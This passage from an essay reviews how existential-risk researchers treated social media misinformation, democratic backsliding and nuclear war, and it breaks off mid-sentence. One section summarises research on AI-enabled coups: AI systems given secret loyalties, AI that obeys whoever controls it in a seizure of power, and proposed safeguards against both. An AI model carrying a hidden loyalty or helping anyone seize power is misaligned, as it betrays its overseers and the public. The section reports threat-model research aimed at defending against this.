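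Each step in the argument that social media increases existential risk needs its own evidence. Ranking algorithms may promote hostile posts without making readers more hostile, and a divided public may still cooperate in an emergency. Some obstacles to cooperation also have little to do with social media. Governments gave confusing advice about masks in 2020, and people distrusted vaccines long before Facebook.

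Seger and colleagues used six imagined crises to study misinformation during crises. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government agency. Experts in information technology, disinformation and crisis response worked through the scenarios together. *Tackling misinformation during crisis* lists them as a global health crisis, the character assassination of a public figure, a state campaign of fake news, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction.

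For each crisis, the participants drew a map of who was involved and how they affected one another. The map for the health crisis shows adversaries, groups trying to contain the crisis, the public and other interested parties, and possible interventions. Such a map can show, for instance, that a health agency and a propagandist are competing for the same people's attention. The field's 2008 survey had no way to record such links.

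Four weaknesses recurred across the six crises. People can spread falsehoods more easily than before, whether through malice or by mistake. Readers have too much to read, so publishers sacrifice accuracy to get attention. Closed communities form quickly online and reject challenges to their views. New technology makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. Seger and colleagues recommended making false information harder to spread, certifying trustworthy sources, and watching for sudden changes in what people are sharing. They also warned in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* against treating the threats as a "laundry list" with a narrow fix for each, because fixing one problem can make another worse.

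The pandemic scenario was a good choice. According to *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), in the newsletter distillations/constellations, the scenario work dates from 2018 and included a pandemic with rumours about its origin and heavy disinformation, which put an extra burden on health services. Seger says in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026) that the earlier exercises anticipated the communication failures of Covid-19. They may have, but the full report appeared seven months after the pandemic began, too late to help governments prepare. Scenarios also show how something could go wrong but not how likely it is, and a workshop of people who worry about disinformation will tend to find that it matters.

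In September 2025 thirty experts in Britain still used this method to work through four new crises. In one, hostile states slowly undermine confidence in British banks, real but small thefts come to light, and fake videos of trusted financial figures help to start a run. False rumours can lead customers to withdraw money even from a solvent bank, as happened to Metro Bank in 2019 when rumours spread on WhatsApp. False information could therefore cause the same doubt among lenders that spread the 2008 crisis.

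### What studies find about politics

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of the evidence. It covers 496 articles, most of them from the five years before its last search in September 2021. The review classes 354 links reported in these articles, between digital media use and ten kinds of political outcome, as good or bad for democracy. Only 24 articles used methods that can establish causation, such as field experiments, or natural experiments in which an outside event changes who gets access.

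Greater social media use was associated with more political participation and, less consistently, more political knowledge, but also with lower trust in institutions, more polarisation and more support for populists. The 24 articles that examined causal effects mostly agreed. The good effects appeared more often in emerging democracies and the bad ones in established democracies. It is hard to judge whether lower trust is harmful, since a loss of faith in an authoritarian government may help to bring about democracy.

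The review has two weaknesses that affect how worrying its findings are. It counts the direction of results but not their size, so a tiny effect weighs as much as a huge one. It may also miss studies that found no effect, if those went unpublished. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues asked other researchers for unpublished work but received none that met their criteria, and only 13 of the 354 results came from studies with plans registered in advance.

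Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that a later team repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and confirmed its findings. This strengthens the evidence for the associations, but not for causation, on which the reviewers differ. Stephan Lewandowsky said in University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* that social media use causes polarisation and lower trust in mature democracies. After the replication, Lisa Oswald said researchers urgently needed to find out "What causes what?"

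Experiments on individual users answer that question more directly. The largest took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design trials with consenting users. In one trial, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the researchers showed 23,377 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side. The researchers detected no change in eight measures of attitude, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

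Three companion trials had similar results. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change. In another trial, Guess's team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and users learned less news but did not become less polarised. Allcott and colleagues recruited about 35,000 users and paid some to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. Those who left took less part in politics, mainly online, but their turnout hardly changed.

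| Outcome | Review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues | Trials around the 2020 US election |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | Mostly higher with more use | No measurable effect in any of the four |
| Trust | Mostly lower with more use | Leaving the platforms hardly changed views of the election's legitimacy |
| Knowledge | More often higher than lower | Lower without reshared posts, otherwise little change overall |
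| Turnout and other participation | Mostly higher with more use | Turnout almost unchanged, less online activity after leaving |

The two columns differ most on polarisation. The trials have the stronger design, but they cover one country during one unusually heated campaign, when most voters had already made up their minds. In 2024 researchers led from the University of Massachusetts pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit untrustworthy news, so the standard feed in the trials may have been milder than usual. An earlier experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, did make them less polarised on policy questions, but also less informed about the news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help*, a later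 randomised study, supports the finding on knowledge.

Two experiments on X found larger effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* in November 2025 on a ten-day trial with 1,256 users during the 2024 US campaign. Their browser tool used a large language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and moved those posts up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of them made users warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made users colder by a similar amount. Piccardi's team compared this with about three years of the long-run change in American attitudes. As Milli and colleagues note, moving hostile posts down did not make users like or share less, which weakens the claim that companies must sacrifice profit to reduce hostility.

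Germain Gauthier and colleagues published the other experiment in *Nature* in 2026. In 2023 they assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Users who switched away from it did not move back, because they had followed conservative activists while using it and kept seeing their posts. Neither switch had a significant effect on dislike of the other party.

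This may help explain why the Facebook trials found so little. They removed ranking for people who had used it for years, after it had already influenced whom they followed. Piccardi's team also acted directly on hostile posts, while the Facebook teams changed the source or order of all posts, the large majority of which have nothing to do with politics.

### Why a trial can miss the effect on a society

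A trial compares users whose feeds differ, but all of them live in the same country, with the same politicians and newspapers. Suppose ranked feeds have made candidates nastier, because insults spread, and this has raised everyone's hostility by ten points, while a person's own feed adds one more. A trial that changes the feed will measure the one-point effect and miss the other ten. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the Facebook trials, which could not measure how people change what they write when ranking rewards some kinds of post.

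Some effects also pass from person to person. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. James Fowler and colleagues compared them with users who saw no message, and estimated in 2012 that it had produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of people who saw it. The direct effect on each person was well under one percentage point, so a trial of a few thousand people would probably not have detected it.

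But the gap in the trials does not prove that a large hidden effect exists. In 2017 Levi Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation in the United States had grown fastest among the oldest Americans, who used the internet and social media least. Perhaps television and politicians spread hostility from younger users to older people, but American polarisation was also rising well before Facebook existed. Measures of democratic decline have worsened as social media has spread, but that coincidence alone does not establish the cause.

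The evidence is stronger on violence, though it comes from fewer places. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite causal studies in which digital media helped spread ethnic hate crime, in both democratic and authoritarian countries. In Russia this happened only where nationalist feeling was already strong, so an average over the whole population would hide the danger. The effect was greatest for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that social media helped people organise.

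### Late, or sensibly cautious?

Critics can argue that the field was late to recognise the political effects of social media as a serious risk factor. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote in 2008 that much of the damage in a disaster comes from its effects on social order, and Covid-19 showed how badly rumours can hamper a response that depends on public cooperation. Small effects on the average user may still decide a close election or start a riot. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey now rank misinformation among the gravest short-term risks.

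Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that societies need an increasing ability to share reliable information. If future dangers require faster and wider cooperation than past ones, a society whose ability stays the same may become unable to cope. She does not claim that information is in an especially dire state, or that threats to it will get much worse, so her argument would hold even if social media feeds turned out to do little harm. According to Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, she divides that ability into three parts: whether people can get good information, how free their surroundings are of falsehood, and how well they tell one from the other. The argument gives good reason to work on epistemic security but less reason to blame social media, since a country might do more for all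 three by improving its schools or local newspapers.

Defenders of the field can argue that the measured effects are small or mixed, and that restraint was reasonable because the problem was not neglected: thousands of political scientists, journalists and regulators were already working on it after 2016. Vendrov and Nixon conceded in October 2021 that the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative", though they did not think their main argument depended on it.

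Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued on the forum that without a clear problem to fix, outsiders cannot tell whether a given change to a recommender system will do good or harm, so the expected benefit is low. For example, a platform that lets people describe what they want to see might help them look for proof that their opponents are terrible. One that rewards posts for bridging divides might stop showing politics at all and leave the public ignorant. An engineer who had worked on Netflix's recommender said he did not know what it would mean for a recommender to be aligned with its users, or how to measure it. Others suggested asking users whether the service improved their lives, but the engineer replied that few people give ratings, and that what they say they want differs from what they watch.

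Vendrov answered that some changes would be good in most circumstances, such as ranking by what users say they value on reflection. Milli and colleagues later tested a version of this idea by re-ranking about twenty tweets per person according to whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because re-ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Guess's team found that a chronological feed also had a drawback, as it showed users more content from untrustworthy sources. Shah's doubt was therefore well founded for both of the most obvious remedies.

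His objection is weaker against research, which need not change anyone's feed. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collected cases in which companies had altered real recommender systems to serve human values. Piccardi's team has since shown that outsiders can test a precise change to a feed without the platform's permission. A funder in 2017 could have paid for more work of this kind, although the language models that made their trial on X possible came later.

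The defence also relies on results from 2023 onwards, which cannot justify a choice made in 2016, when nobody had run the large trials. The good reason to stay out then was that many people were already studying the subject, but that applied much more to elections and fake news than to how a misinformed public would behave in a global catastrophe. Few people outside the field had a reason to study that question, and the field had a pandemic scenario by 2018. Research on the public's behaviour would have been more useful if published before 2020.

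## Democratic backsliding

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press or civil liberties by an elected government. Social media may help to cause it, though nobody knows how much. Existential-risk researchers had done more early work related to this problem than to banks or news feeds. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) included a chapter on permanent world tyranny, but hardly anyone in the field had written about how a free country becomes less free.

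### Caplan and the lasting tyranny

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. In his account, totalitarian rulers need terror because people resist their attempts to remake human nature. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Yet the main ones did not last long, and Caplan asked whether that was inevitable or luck.

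Caplan thought past totalitarian regimes had ended largely through luck. Hitler's ended only because other countries destroyed it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Communist rule was very secure even while millions starved. Among their successors, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in all but name, and Gorbachev's modest reforms got out of control. Caplan argued that these leaders could have continued as before but no longer wanted to. They had lost faith, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

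A regime that shuts out the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, stops learning from other countries, falls behind, and may become weak enough for a neighbour to overthrow. Totalitarian rulers therefore have to choose between exposing their heirs to foreign ideas and falling behind their rivals. A totalitarian world government would escape this choice, because it would have no rivals and its elite would have no other system to compare it with. A world split among a few totalitarian states would nearly escape it too.

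Caplan then looked for developments that could bring this about. He feared brain scans or genetic tests that could expose doubters inside the ruling party, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. Better surveillance worried him less, since the secret police had managed without it. He also feared that unions of countries might grow and merge, as the European Union had grown out of a trading bloc. Another fear was of movements that demand great sacrifices to avert some grave danger. He included those driven by exaggerated alarm about global catastrophes, so the chapter is partly a warning to the book's other contributors.

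He put a 5% probability on a world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts for a thousand more. He also gave estimates that depend on what else happens:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
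| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

These figures imply that Caplan gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, since 25% of 20% is 5%. Almost all the danger comes from countries merging. He admitted that such numbers are much harder to refine than the odds of an asteroid strike, and offered them mainly to make disagreements clearer.

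By this reckoning, backsliding hardly matters, since the probability would stay at 0.1% if dozens of countries became less free but none disappeared. Caplan touched on the subject in two footnotes but did not pursue it. In one, he observed that ordinary authoritarian governments, which repress opponents without trying to remake everyone, have been durable and are arguably still the most common kind. In the other, he predicted that any world government would begin as a democracy, with at least a modest probability of turning totalitarian later. His main scenario depends on that change, but he did not explain how it would happen. He recommended keeping many separate governments, restricting the state's use of genetic technology, and teaching people about the crimes of Lenin, Stalin and Mao, but he gave no advice about courts, newspapers or election officials.

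His argument does give a reason to worry about backsliding, although he did not state it. If free countries cause tyrants' heirs to lose faith in tyranny, the world loses some of its protection against tyranny whenever a large free country stops being free.

### How elected leaders do it

Most recent backsliding comes from elected leaders who slowly gather power, according to Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). These leaders rarely stuff ballot boxes and instead weaken supports of democracy that are harder to observe, such as independent judges, a critical press and active civic groups.

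*How To Safeguard Democracy* (Evelyn H., 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the process into three stages:

1. The leader heats up politics, which encourages supporters and frightens critics into silence before any law has changed.
2. The government uses powers it already has. It moves public money from critics to friends, replaces officials it considers disloyal, and brings lawsuits that exhaust opponents even when they win.
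3. Once the courts can no longer stop it, the government changes the rules on elections, the press or citizenship.

Hungary is a well-known case. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in 2010, which gave it two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. The party lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once, and redrew the electoral districts. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with about 45% of the vote. The government did all this through legislation, without mass terror or closed borders.

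Comparison with richer neighbours demoralised Soviet officials, but it has less effect on a government of this kind. Caplan made the same point about authoritarian rule in general. Many such regimes provide reasonable prosperity, so they can let their people travel and trade without much risk.

Researchers could have seen signs of democratic backsliding by 2008. *The Democratic Rollback*, an article by the political scientist Larry Diamond, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* that spring, and country scores from Freedom House, an American monitoring group, had begun to slip. But other measures of democracy were still rising, and Viktor Orbán, who later weakened Hungary's democracy, was in opposition. Existential-risk researchers therefore had a better excuse for overlooking backsliding in 2008 than in 2018.

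### How large is the decline?

The most widely quoted figures come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks thousands of scholars specific questions about the countries they know best and combines the answers. Its 2025 report put the share of people living in democracies at 51% in 2004 and 28% in 2024. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 50% in 2005 and 26% in 2025, and counts 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more so.

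India's reclassification accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 24-point drop. The country has nearly 18% of the world's people, and V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy, a state whose elections are too unfair to count as democratic. V-Dem treats India as a clear case but puts Indonesia and Mexico close to the line between democracy and autocracy. If those two counted as democracies, the 2025 share would rise by about five points.

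V-Dem also scores each country from 0 to 1 on an index that combines fair elections with checks on the government. The size of the world's decline depends on how much weight each country gets:

| Weighting | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | Level now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

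For existential risk, population-weighted measures of democracy are more useful than the unweighted ones political scientists usually use, because a few large countries hold most of the nuclear weapons and develop most of the advanced technology. The United States is the most important recent case. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years. Their score for Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while their scores for American elections stayed stable.

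Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubt that the world as a whole has become less democratic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they used indicators that take little judgment to record. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. The number of leaders who evade term limits has not risen. Governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer have been killed for their work.

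Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' scores. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods, or experts may have become stricter after years of alarming news. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are consistently harsh or lenient, but it assumes that each expert's standards do not change over time.

In their reply, Knutsen and colleagues, who help to run V-Dem, argue that Little and Meng measured too little of what democracy involves. They say facts about elections miss a government that takes control of the courts but leaves elections alone. They also point out that each expert answers narrow questions, such as how much violence there was at an election, rather than rating "democracy" as a whole, so general pessimism would have to distort many separate answers. They concede that the model could not correct the scores if all the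 experts on a country became stricter at the same time.

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, V-Dem's researchers (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) then tested directly for pessimism among its experts. They surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of the total, and 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide in the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about the world before asking about their own country. On a scale from 0 (a large decline) to 1 (a large improvement), this half rated their own country's trend at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking about the world first also made them significantly more pessimistic about the quality of local restaurants, at 0.63 against 0.71.

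Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep a general mood from affecting their judgments about their own subject. But the restaurant result shows that mood can spread to other judgments, and the margin of error on the democracy question is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants. A single question asked a minute earlier also cannot reproduce the influence of ten years of headlines.

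In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a reply to critics, Little and Meng stress that nobody disputed their main finding that electoral competition has held up. Anyone who believes in a general decline has to explain why leaders who weaken people's rights do not stay in power longer. Voters may be punishing them, or the attempts may be no more common than before. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow thinks the dispute is also partly about what "objective" means, and she distinguishes three aspects of objectivity in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025). A guide by the research group Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends choosing the measure to suit the question, since expert scores risk bias and factual indicators can miss what is difficult to count.

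Both sides agree that some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, have backslid. Little and Meng's election data end in 2020, before the sharp fall in the American scores. The evidence for a worldwide wave is therefore contested, but the evidence of decline in several large countries is much stronger. The field's concern depends mainly on those countries.

### Attention inside effective altruism

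In June 2020, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours included the subject in Arden Koehler's list of problem areas that might deserve more attention. By 2022 the organisation called safeguarding liberal democracy a "potential highest priority", meaning that it might prove to be a top problem if examined properly.

Two pieces on improving democracy appeared a day apart in July 2021. Hauke Hillebrandt wrote about reducing populism and improving democracy, evidence-based policy and public rationality. Tom Barnes and Marie Buhl, for the research group Rethink Priorities, proposed a framework for judging work on democracy by its effects on the far future. According to the EA Forum's *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, they argued that many features of liberal democracy support goals such as less conflict between great powers, wider moral concern, and a healthy effective altruism movement.

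Little followed for several years. By late May 2026 the forum listed 55 posts under the subject's tag, including two from 2023, five from 2024, fourteen from 2025 and sixteen from the first five months of 2026. Tags are a rough measure, and not every tagged post is about backsliding, but the timing suggests that many members became interested only after the change in the United States.

The new interest came with complaints. In March 2026 a member asked why anti-fascism was not a bigger topic at the movement's conferences, and the post became the third most upvoted on the list. In the comments, one critic, who had helped organise an unofficial democracy event beside the San Francisco conference, alleged that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conferences, had refused to allow talks on democracy there. The critic said the centre had cited the rules for tax-exempt charities,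 but suspected that it was really afraid of the government. By the critic's account, a staff member who had no part in setting the policy had said it was more likely the result of haste than strategy.

### Reasons for staying out

The legal worry is part of a broader one about partisanship. Tax-exempt American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, but they may discuss policy and study institutions. A movement that wants laws on AI could also hurt its chances of getting them if it angers one of the two main parties. *How To Safeguard Democracy* favours more work on the subject, but warns that standards of evidence often fall as a group becomes more ideological.

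Backsliding happens under both left-wing and right-wing governments. V-Dem's recent cases include Mexico under the left and Argentina under the right. In any single country, though, the government responsible usually belongs to one side, and even careful research will look hostile to its supporters. This is a good reason to avoid election campaigns, especially in the United States, but a much weaker reason to avoid research or grants to groups in other countries.

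The second objection is that the field is crowded. Thousands of organisations defend democracy, but almost nobody studies its permanent loss. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a stable totalitarian regime below 1% and identifies nobody who works on that problem alone. It estimates that $10 million to $100 million goes to related work, including efforts against backsliding. That total looks low, since the National Endowment for Democracy alone has received around $300 million a year from the US Congress.

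Democracy work is a crowded field, but parts of it can still be neglected. Activists often choose tactics by intuition, and few people connect them with research on what works. Power for Democracies, an evaluator with roots in effective altruism, has tried to fill that gap. Its first three recommendations, published recently, are the Media and Law Studies Association in Turkey, the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales in Argentina, and Freedom2Vote in the United States. The field also became less crowded in 2025, when the US government dismantled its foreign aid agency, one of the world's largest funders of democracy programmes.

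The remaining doubt is whether outsiders can do anything useful. 80,000 Hours notes that totalitarian states have usually fallen through war, resistance or a failed succession, which individuals can hardly influence. That applies to regimes already in place, but countries in the early stages of decline do recover. Ten of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic are reversing an earlier decline, and Nord and colleagues find that about 70% of autocracies that start to democratise succeed. That figure leaves out autocracies that never start, and nobody has shown how much donors contributed to the successes. *How To Safeguard Democracy* has no figures comparing how well different kinds of help work. Tractability is therefore the most serious of the three objections, though more research could reduce the doubt.

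### Does backsliding raise existential risk?

Democratic backsliding might be a risk factor if less democratic governments are more aggressive, handle crises worse, or cannot correct their mistakes. Almost nobody claims that it could kill everyone directly, and it would be an existential risk in itself only if the loss of freedom became permanent.

**Aggression abroad.** Established democracies have very rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other, which is among the most robust findings in the study of war. Democracies do fight autocracies, so when a large democracy becomes an autocracy, this pattern no longer covers its relations with the remaining democracies. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries with weak institutions can be especially prone to war when they are halfway through a transition to democracy. If weak institutions are the cause,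 backsliding countries may also be prone to war, but those that decline into stable autocracy might not be.

Democratic backsliding can worsen a country's response to crises. Caplan argued that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news because warning of a looming disaster comes close to disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed some 30 million people, and the economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. In early 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new coronavirus.

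Secretive governments can also be effective once they take a danger seriously, as Caplan noted of Stalin's rapid development of nuclear weapons. Many democracies handled Covid-19 badly too. The evidence is strongest for extreme regimes and much weaker for countries like Hungary, where critics can still publish.

**Loss of error correction.** A free press exposes mistakes, and elections let voters remove the people who made them. Nord and colleagues report that freedom of expression has declined in 44 countries over the past ten years and improved in 11. But if Little and Meng are right, incumbents still lose elections as often as before. This suggests that the ability to notice mistakes has weakened more than the ability to vote out a government.

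**Lock-in.** The argument is weakest on lock-in, since no modern autocracy has proved permanent. Little and Meng point to research showing that autocracies with parties, legislatures and courts last longer than one-man rule, so a government that keeps the forms of democracy may be harder to remove than one that drops them. But longer rule is still far from permanent rule, which would need something like Caplan's world government, or technology that solves the problem of succession.

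A philosophical objection applies to all four. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, J. Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons argue that nobody knows which political system would keep existential risk lowest. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Such people would care a great deal about existential risk, and might doubt that democracy is the best protection against it. Most voters have little reason to learn about complex dangers or correct their own biases, and politicians who want to win the next election prefer visible benefits now to protection against disasters far in the future.

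People can't settle the matter by experience either, because an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to compare results. Porter and Gibbons conclude that justice should leave room for experiments with some non-democratic systems. They do not claim that democracy is worse. They accept that today's democracies arguably outperform today's non-democracies, but they doubt that democratic institutions are the main reason.

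Their argument casts doubt on any claim that democracy is the best possible system. It does much less to show that backsliding is harmless, because a backsliding country becomes an ordinary autocracy, not a carefully designed alternative. Experiments with political systems are also useful only if people can abandon the ones that fail, and would-be autocrats try to remove that ability. It is therefore plausible to treat backsliding as a risk factor. The strongest support for doing so is the democratic peace, but nobody has convincingly estimated how much risk backsliding adds.

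### The concern returns through AI

In 2006 Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might use it to subdue all the others, without countries first merging gradually. Caplan replied in a footnote to his 2008 chapter that modern communications made it highly implausible that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do this. Researchers returned to the question seriously about seventeen years later.

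*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued that advanced AI could make it easier to seize power. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. When hard-line Communists tried to take over in Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did this work instead, they might obey whoever controlled them.

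Davidson and colleagues identified three main dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others then trust and use widely. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. The safeguards they proposed include rules against AI helping with a coup, checks for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. They considered both military coups and elected leaders who use AI to remove the limits on their power, so their argument covered both backsliding and lasting tyranny.

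This also bears on Caplan's problem of succession. He feared technology that could detect doubters within a ruling party, but a ruler with an AI workforce would need fewer people who might come to doubt. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argued that democracy could fade without anyone plotting to end it. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, and would need both much less if AI did most of the work.

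The subject has since become more central to the field. 80,000 Hours has published a long article on extreme concentrations of power through AI, and in January 2026 it released an interview with Duvenaud on why even AI that does what its users want could end democracy. In May 2026 a contributor to the EA Forum asked why people who care about the far future had become so much less focused on human extinction.

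Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about systems that may soon exist. Some of the proposed safeguards also depend on institutions that are weakening. For example, a legislature might insist that several branches of government share access to the most powerful AI. By V-Dem's measure, legislatures' power over the executive has declined in 21 countries over the past ten years and grown in four. The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, had one of the steepest recent declines.

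## Nuclear and great-power war before and after 2022

Existential-risk researchers underweighted great-power war, meaning war fought directly between major military powers. They had never overlooked war, least of all nuclear war, which had worried scientists since 1945. They listed it, estimated its probability and published a chapter on it. But they spent little money or time on great-power war, even when one of their own estimates ranked it far above subjects they did study. This began to change only a few years before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

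### War on the 2008 list

In the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the astronomer Martin Rees warned that the threat of global nuclear catastrophe might be only "in temporary abeyance". He wrote that new superpowers might one day face each other and handle the stand-off with less skill or luck than leaders had in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Bostrom and Cirkovic added that relations between the United States and Russia might worsen until a crisis set off a nuclear war. They counted nuclear war among the risks that were already substantial or would become so within about ten years.

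Joseph Cirincione, an American nuclear weapons expert, wrote the chapter on nuclear war. He judged the threat of global thermonuclear war to be "near-zero", but pointed out that even a small chance each year adds up over decades. The world had about 26,000 warheads in 2007, down from 65,000 in 1986, and the United States and Russia held 96% of them. Each kept thousands ready to launch within fifteen minutes.

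Cirincione mainly feared that a nuclear war would start by mistake. If American satellites or radar seem to detect incoming missiles, crews have three minutes to reach a first judgment. An officer then has 30 seconds to brief the president, who has at most twelve minutes to decide. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before he concluded it was a false alarm.

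He also discussed regional disputes that might lead to war. He thought India and Pakistan were the countries most likely to use nuclear weapons first, and saw some chance that the United States and China would stumble into a nuclear exchange over Taiwan. The regions he considered dangerous stretched from the Middle East through South Asia to Northeast Asia and did not include Europe. He counted Ukraine, which gave up its Soviet warheads in the 1990s, as a disarmament success. He did note that Russia had spent little on its conventional forces and so relied more heavily on its nuclear ones, which may help explain its nuclear threats in 2022.

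Bostrom and Cirkovic conceded that conventional war "would surely deserve" a chapter but did not include one. The omission also weakens the nuclear chapter, because two nuclear powers are most likely to use their nuclear weapons deliberately during a conventional war that one of them is losing. Cirincione explained in detail how a false alarm could lead to a launch, but nobody gave the same attention to how a war between major powers might begin and escalate.

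At the July 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, Cirincione was hopeful because senior conservatives and liberals, British leaders and several American presidential candidates had endorsed deep cuts in nuclear weapons and a ban on testing them. Less than three weeks after the conference closed, Russia went to war with Georgia. His hope was still reasonable, since in 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. But he had based it on a consensus among Western experts, which helps little when Russia and the West fall out over a third country.

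In his summary of the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg listed nuclear war among the near-term risks and said it seemed to be making a comeback. He attributed this to new computer simulations of nuclear winter, in which most people die from failed harvests. He did not mention any change in relations between the great powers.

### Putting odds on a war

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, the field's best-known estimate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explained that this figure multiplies a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's prospects.

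Ord had expected a higher number. He lowered it because the scientists who now study nuclear winter do not suggest that it would kill everyone and, when asked, say they can't see how it could. New Zealand, for instance, is an unlikely target, can fish, and might well keep an industrial society going. His remaining 2% is mostly an allowance for the unknown. Nobody proposed nuclear winter until 38 years after the first bombs, so there may be other undiscovered effects. A new arms race might also produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons.

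Ord treated great-power war as a risk factor. He put total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, and guessed that making great-power war impossible would cut this by about a tenth, a reduction of 1 in 60. Countries would cooperate more and build fewer dangerous weapons. On these figures, great-power war adds about seventeen times as much existential risk as nuclear war does directly. The guess had no calculation behind it, and it includes the effects of rivalry and fear as well as fighting. But Ord's figures were the field's most widely read, and if other researchers had acted on them, great-power war would have been one of their largest subjects.

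Luisa Rodriguez of Rethink Priorities (2019) estimated the chance that a nuclear war happens at all, whatever its consequences. Her estimate was the fifth post in a series that had already covered the American and Russian arsenals, the famine that might follow a war and, in Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed*, the direct deaths. For a war between the United States and Russia she drew on three sources:

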